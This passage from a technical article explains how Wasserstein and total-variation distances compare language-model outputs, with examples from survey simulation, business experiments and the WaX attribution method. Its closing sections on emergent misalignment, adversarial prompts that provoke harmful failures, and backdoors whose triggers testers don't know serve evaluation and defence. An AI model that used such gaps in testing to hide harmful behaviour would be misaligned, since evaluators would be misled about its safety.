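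Gemini 3 Flash got the mean almost exactly right, so its distance comes from the shape of its distribution, with 63% of its predictions in one category. Printing the signed change in the mean next to W1 lets readers see this. The change is harder to read with embeddings, where it is a list of perhaps thousands of unlabelled numbers.

Changes of length or format can hide other changes in behaviour. Suppose an update reformats a model's answers, which moves each one by 0.30 in the embedding space, and also makes its advice less cautious, which moves each one by 0.05 at right angles to the first shift. The W1 distance between the old and new answers is $\sqrt{0.30^2 + 0.05^2}$, or 0.304. If the developer then restores the old level of caution, W1 falls only to 0.300, so an analyst who tracks it would see almost no improvement.

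Stripping the formatting before embedding helps, and so does cutting all texts to a common length, as Nieth and colleagues did. But these steps can also remove evidence. For example, an analyst who keeps only the first 400 tokens of each answer may miss that the new version has stopped putting safety warnings at the end.

### Mean and spread

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* gave eleven language models the same instructions as the human participants in nine published experiments on business decisions. The models often reproduced the direction of the original effects, with Qwen-72B doing so in seven of the nine experiments, but their distributions of answers were still visibly different from the human ones. The paper splits this gap into a difference in mean and a difference in spread.

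The study's closer analysis of LLaMA-70B found that differences in spread accounted for more than 70% of the distance in four experiments, while differences in the mean dominated in two others. In one task, people ordered stock of a high-profit product. Their orders covered a wide range, but even strong models kept choosing the same few quantities.

Percentages like these need care because W1 doesn't split into parts that add up. For example, if two bell curves differ by 1 in their means and by 1 in their standard deviations, W1 between them is 1.17. It would be 1.00 if only the means differed, and 0.80 if only the standard deviations did. The mean's share is therefore 86% if we count the distance it produces alone, and 32% if we count how much the distance would fall without it. Squared W2 splits exactly between the two differences, and the mean's share is 50%.

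Separating error in the mean from error in the spread is still useful, because the two have different remedies. Asking LLaMA-70B to explain its reasoning before deciding mostly changed the mean. In one inventory experiment, its average order rose from 9.2 to 10.0 under one payment scheme and from 7.9 to 9.5 under the other, which brought it closer to the human data. The spread improved in only a few experiments, and in some the overall distance grew. This seems to be partly because the model often repeated the same decision each round, while people kept adjusting theirs. Tuning temperature and other sampling settings reduced the distance more consistently.

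### Individual answers and the overall distribution

A prompt that improves predictions for individuals can make the overall distribution less accurate. Suppose one person answers 1 and another answers 3. A model that predicts 3 for the first and 1 for the second is wrong by 2 points each time, but its predictions have the same distribution as the answers. If a new prompt leads the model to predict 2 for both people, each error falls to 1 point, but W1 rises from 0 to 1.

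The vaccine study found a milder version of this in real data. It varied the style of the prompt and where the respondent's party appeared in it, then used weighted kappa to measure individual agreement. Weighted kappa corrects for chance and penalises large errors more than small ones. It rose in 23 of 24 comparisons, but only seven of these gains remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

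The distances were less consistent. On a question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, a formal prompt reduced W1 by 0.074 for GPT-5.4-mini and by 0.088 for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the exception. Formal prompts raised its W1 by 0.036 on average and its kappa by 0.046. Kappa rose even though the mean squared error also rose slightly. Kappa also depends on the spread of the predictions, which had changed.

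A follow-up experiment with the same model and question tested two features of the formal prompt separately. Listing the respondent's details instead of writing them out in sentences reduced W1 by 0.090, and the formal wording raised it by 0.137. These effects partly cancelled, so the net change in distance was smaller than either one.

Details with no obvious bearing on the question also changed the distance. Giving family income as a bracket instead of a dollar amount raised W1 on the vaccine safety question by 0.118 for GPT-5.4-mini and lowered it by 0.132 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rerunning the original prompt a month or two later lowered W1 by 0.085 for GPT-5.4-mini and raised it by 0.044 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Provider updates may explain some of these later changes, but the study can't separate their effect from variation between runs. Either way, a published distance is specific to the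 prompt and date of the test as well as the model.

A pooled distance also doesn't show which groups the errors affect most. On vaccine safety, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong by 1.62 points on average for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats.

### Why closer is not always better

A distance measures how closely a model resembles the reference, and whether resemblance is desirable depends on the purpose. If 5% of the comments in a human corpus are insults, a model that never writes insults is 0.05 away on that behaviour, and training it to write them 5% of the time would reduce that distance to 0. If the reference is the previous version of a model, fixing a dangerous fault increases the distance.

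In one case from the business experiments, the answer changes with the task. Participants forecast demand from past data, and the study estimated how strongly each one reacted to their latest error. A value of 0 means ignoring the error, and 1 means correcting for all of it.

| Forecaster | Stable demand | Unstable demand |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
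| LLaMA-70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

With stable demand, people overreact badly, and Qwen-72B is the closest of these models to people and the furthest from the best possible value. With unstable demand, people are nearly optimal, and LLaMA-70B is closest both to them and to the best value. These comparisons use a single parameter rather than W1, but under any measure of resemblance a model can be close to people and far from the optimum. For the stable task, a researcher simulating human managers should prefer Qwen-72B, and a company that wants good forecasts should prefer DeepSeek-V3.

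### Tracing a distance to its sources

Several methods break a distance down to show where it comes from. The simplest is to read the pairs of responses in the transport plan that contribute most to the distance. This often suggests what has changed, but the pairs aren't before-and-after versions of the same response, and the best plan may not be unique. In the first section's example of P and Q, one optimal plan moved every answer up by one step and another moved half of them up by two, so the data are equally consistent with a slight change in every response and a large change in half of them.

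The scoring function f from the dual form avoids some of this ambiguity. Peyré shows that every optimal plan moves mass only between points whose difference in f equals the distance between them. In the example, f(x) = x fits both plans and shows that answers have moved upwards. Reading the responses with the highest and lowest values of f is therefore useful alongside reading the pairs.

#### Attribution to features with WaX

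Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, introduce a method called WaX that divides a distance among the features. It computes the optimal plan T, holds it fixed, and splits the cost of each pair according to how much the two points differ in each feature. With W1, straight-line costs and the paper's recommended settings, the contribution of feature i is

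$$R_i = \sum_{k,l} T_{kl}\, \frac{(x_{ki} - y_{li})^2}{\lVert x_k - y_l \rVert}$$

If a plan moves a response by 3 units in one column and 4 in another, the distance is 5. WaX assigns 9/5 = 1.8 of it to the first column and 16/5 = 3.2 to the second. The contributions always add up to the full distance. *Wasserstein distances made explainable* (2026), a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where Naumann works, describes the extra computing time as negligible.

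Naumann and colleagues tested the attributions by keeping or removing the features that each method ranked highest and recomputing the distance. For W1 with straight-line costs, WaX did exactly as well on all six datasets as a simple baseline that splits the plan's distances among the features, because the two methods then differ only by a common factor. WaX had a clearer advantage with other distances. On a robotics dataset with W2, for example, it scored 1.73 against the baseline's 1.17.

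A harder test is whether the attributions match what actually changed. Naumann and colleagues took measurements at two times of day and hid which ones belonged to the same day. They then measured the similarity between each method's W2-based attributions and the true changes, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Data | Equal credit to every feature | WaX with the exact plan |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
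| Household appliances | 0.38 to 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.81 |
| Electricity | 0.84 to 0.94 | 0.83 to 0.88 |

On the electricity data, WaX with the exact plan did worse than giving every feature equal credit, although a variant that spreads mass evenly over all pairs did better. The exact plan probably did worse because it turns one distribution into the other with the least total movement, and the real process may have happened differently. Naumann and colleagues stress that WaX explains the distance and not the underlying change, so any fault in the distance also affects the explanation.

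#### How much of the change named behaviours explain

Attributing part of the distance to a single embedding coordinate is uninformative. An extension of WaX instead identifies directions in the embedding space that account for much of the distance, then matches them with words. Naumann and colleagues applied it to 10,000 images from each of two collections of faces. A single direction accounted for about 26% of the distance. Its opposite ends matched words connected with actresses and with male politicians, reflecting a smaller share of young women in the second collection. Using 100 directions accounted for 84% of the distance, and some of the directions with smaller contributions corresponded to glasses, tennis equipment and photographs of more than one person.

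The same question matters for emergent misalignment, the effect that EMERGE measures. A developer may want to know how much of the total change in a model's output is misalignment and how much is something more mundane, such as shorter answers. One approach is to label every response for a given behaviour, then divide the distance between the label distributions by the distance between the full distributions. With total variation, this share can't exceed 100%, because labelling only merges outcomes, which can't increase the distance.

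Suppose a model's responses fall into four types, and fine-tuning changes their frequencies as follows:

| Type of response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Long and harmless | 80% | 30% |
| Short and harmless | 20% | 50% |
| Long and harmful | 0% | 0% |
| Short and harmful | 0% | 20% |

Total variation is 0.5. Labelling responses only as long or short also gives 0.5, so length explains 100% of the change. Labelling them as harmful or harmless gives 0.2, so harm explains 40%. The shares add up to 140% because they overlap. An analyst who looked only at length would miss that a fifth of the responses are now harmful.

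### Measuring rates and searching for failures

The most direct way to tell whether a model has become more harmful is to compare the rate of each harmful behaviour before and after, with an interval. The change in a rate shows whether the behaviour became more or less common, and it doesn't depend on a ground cost. It is best to report rates separately for each behaviour, as EMERGE does after adjusting for headroom, and for each type of prompt, because opposite changes on harmful and benign requests can cancel out.

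Rates cover only the behaviours somebody has thought to define, and labelling errors matter more as a behaviour becomes rarer. Suppose the true rate of harmful responses doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. With perfect labels, an analyst needs about 24,000 responses per version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% level. If the classifier also flags 1% of harmless responses, the flagged share rises from 1.1% to 1.2%, and the same test needs about 180,000 responses per version. Before the rise, only one in eleven flagged responses is harmful, so somebody has to read the flagged responses.

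Random sampling becomes impractical for very rare failures. Testers need about 3,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand behaviour at least once, and about 3 million for a one-in-a-million behaviour. They can instead write prompts designed to provoke the failure. If 40 out of 1,000 such prompts succeed, they have 40 examples to study, which a distance would not provide.

The resulting 4% is the rate on the test prompts, not in ordinary use. If one ordinary request in 2,000 resembles those prompts, about one ordinary request in 50,000 produces a harmful response of this kind. That estimate depends on how well the test prompts represent the real ones, and it leaves out failures the testers never thought to provoke, including backdoors whose trigger they don't know.
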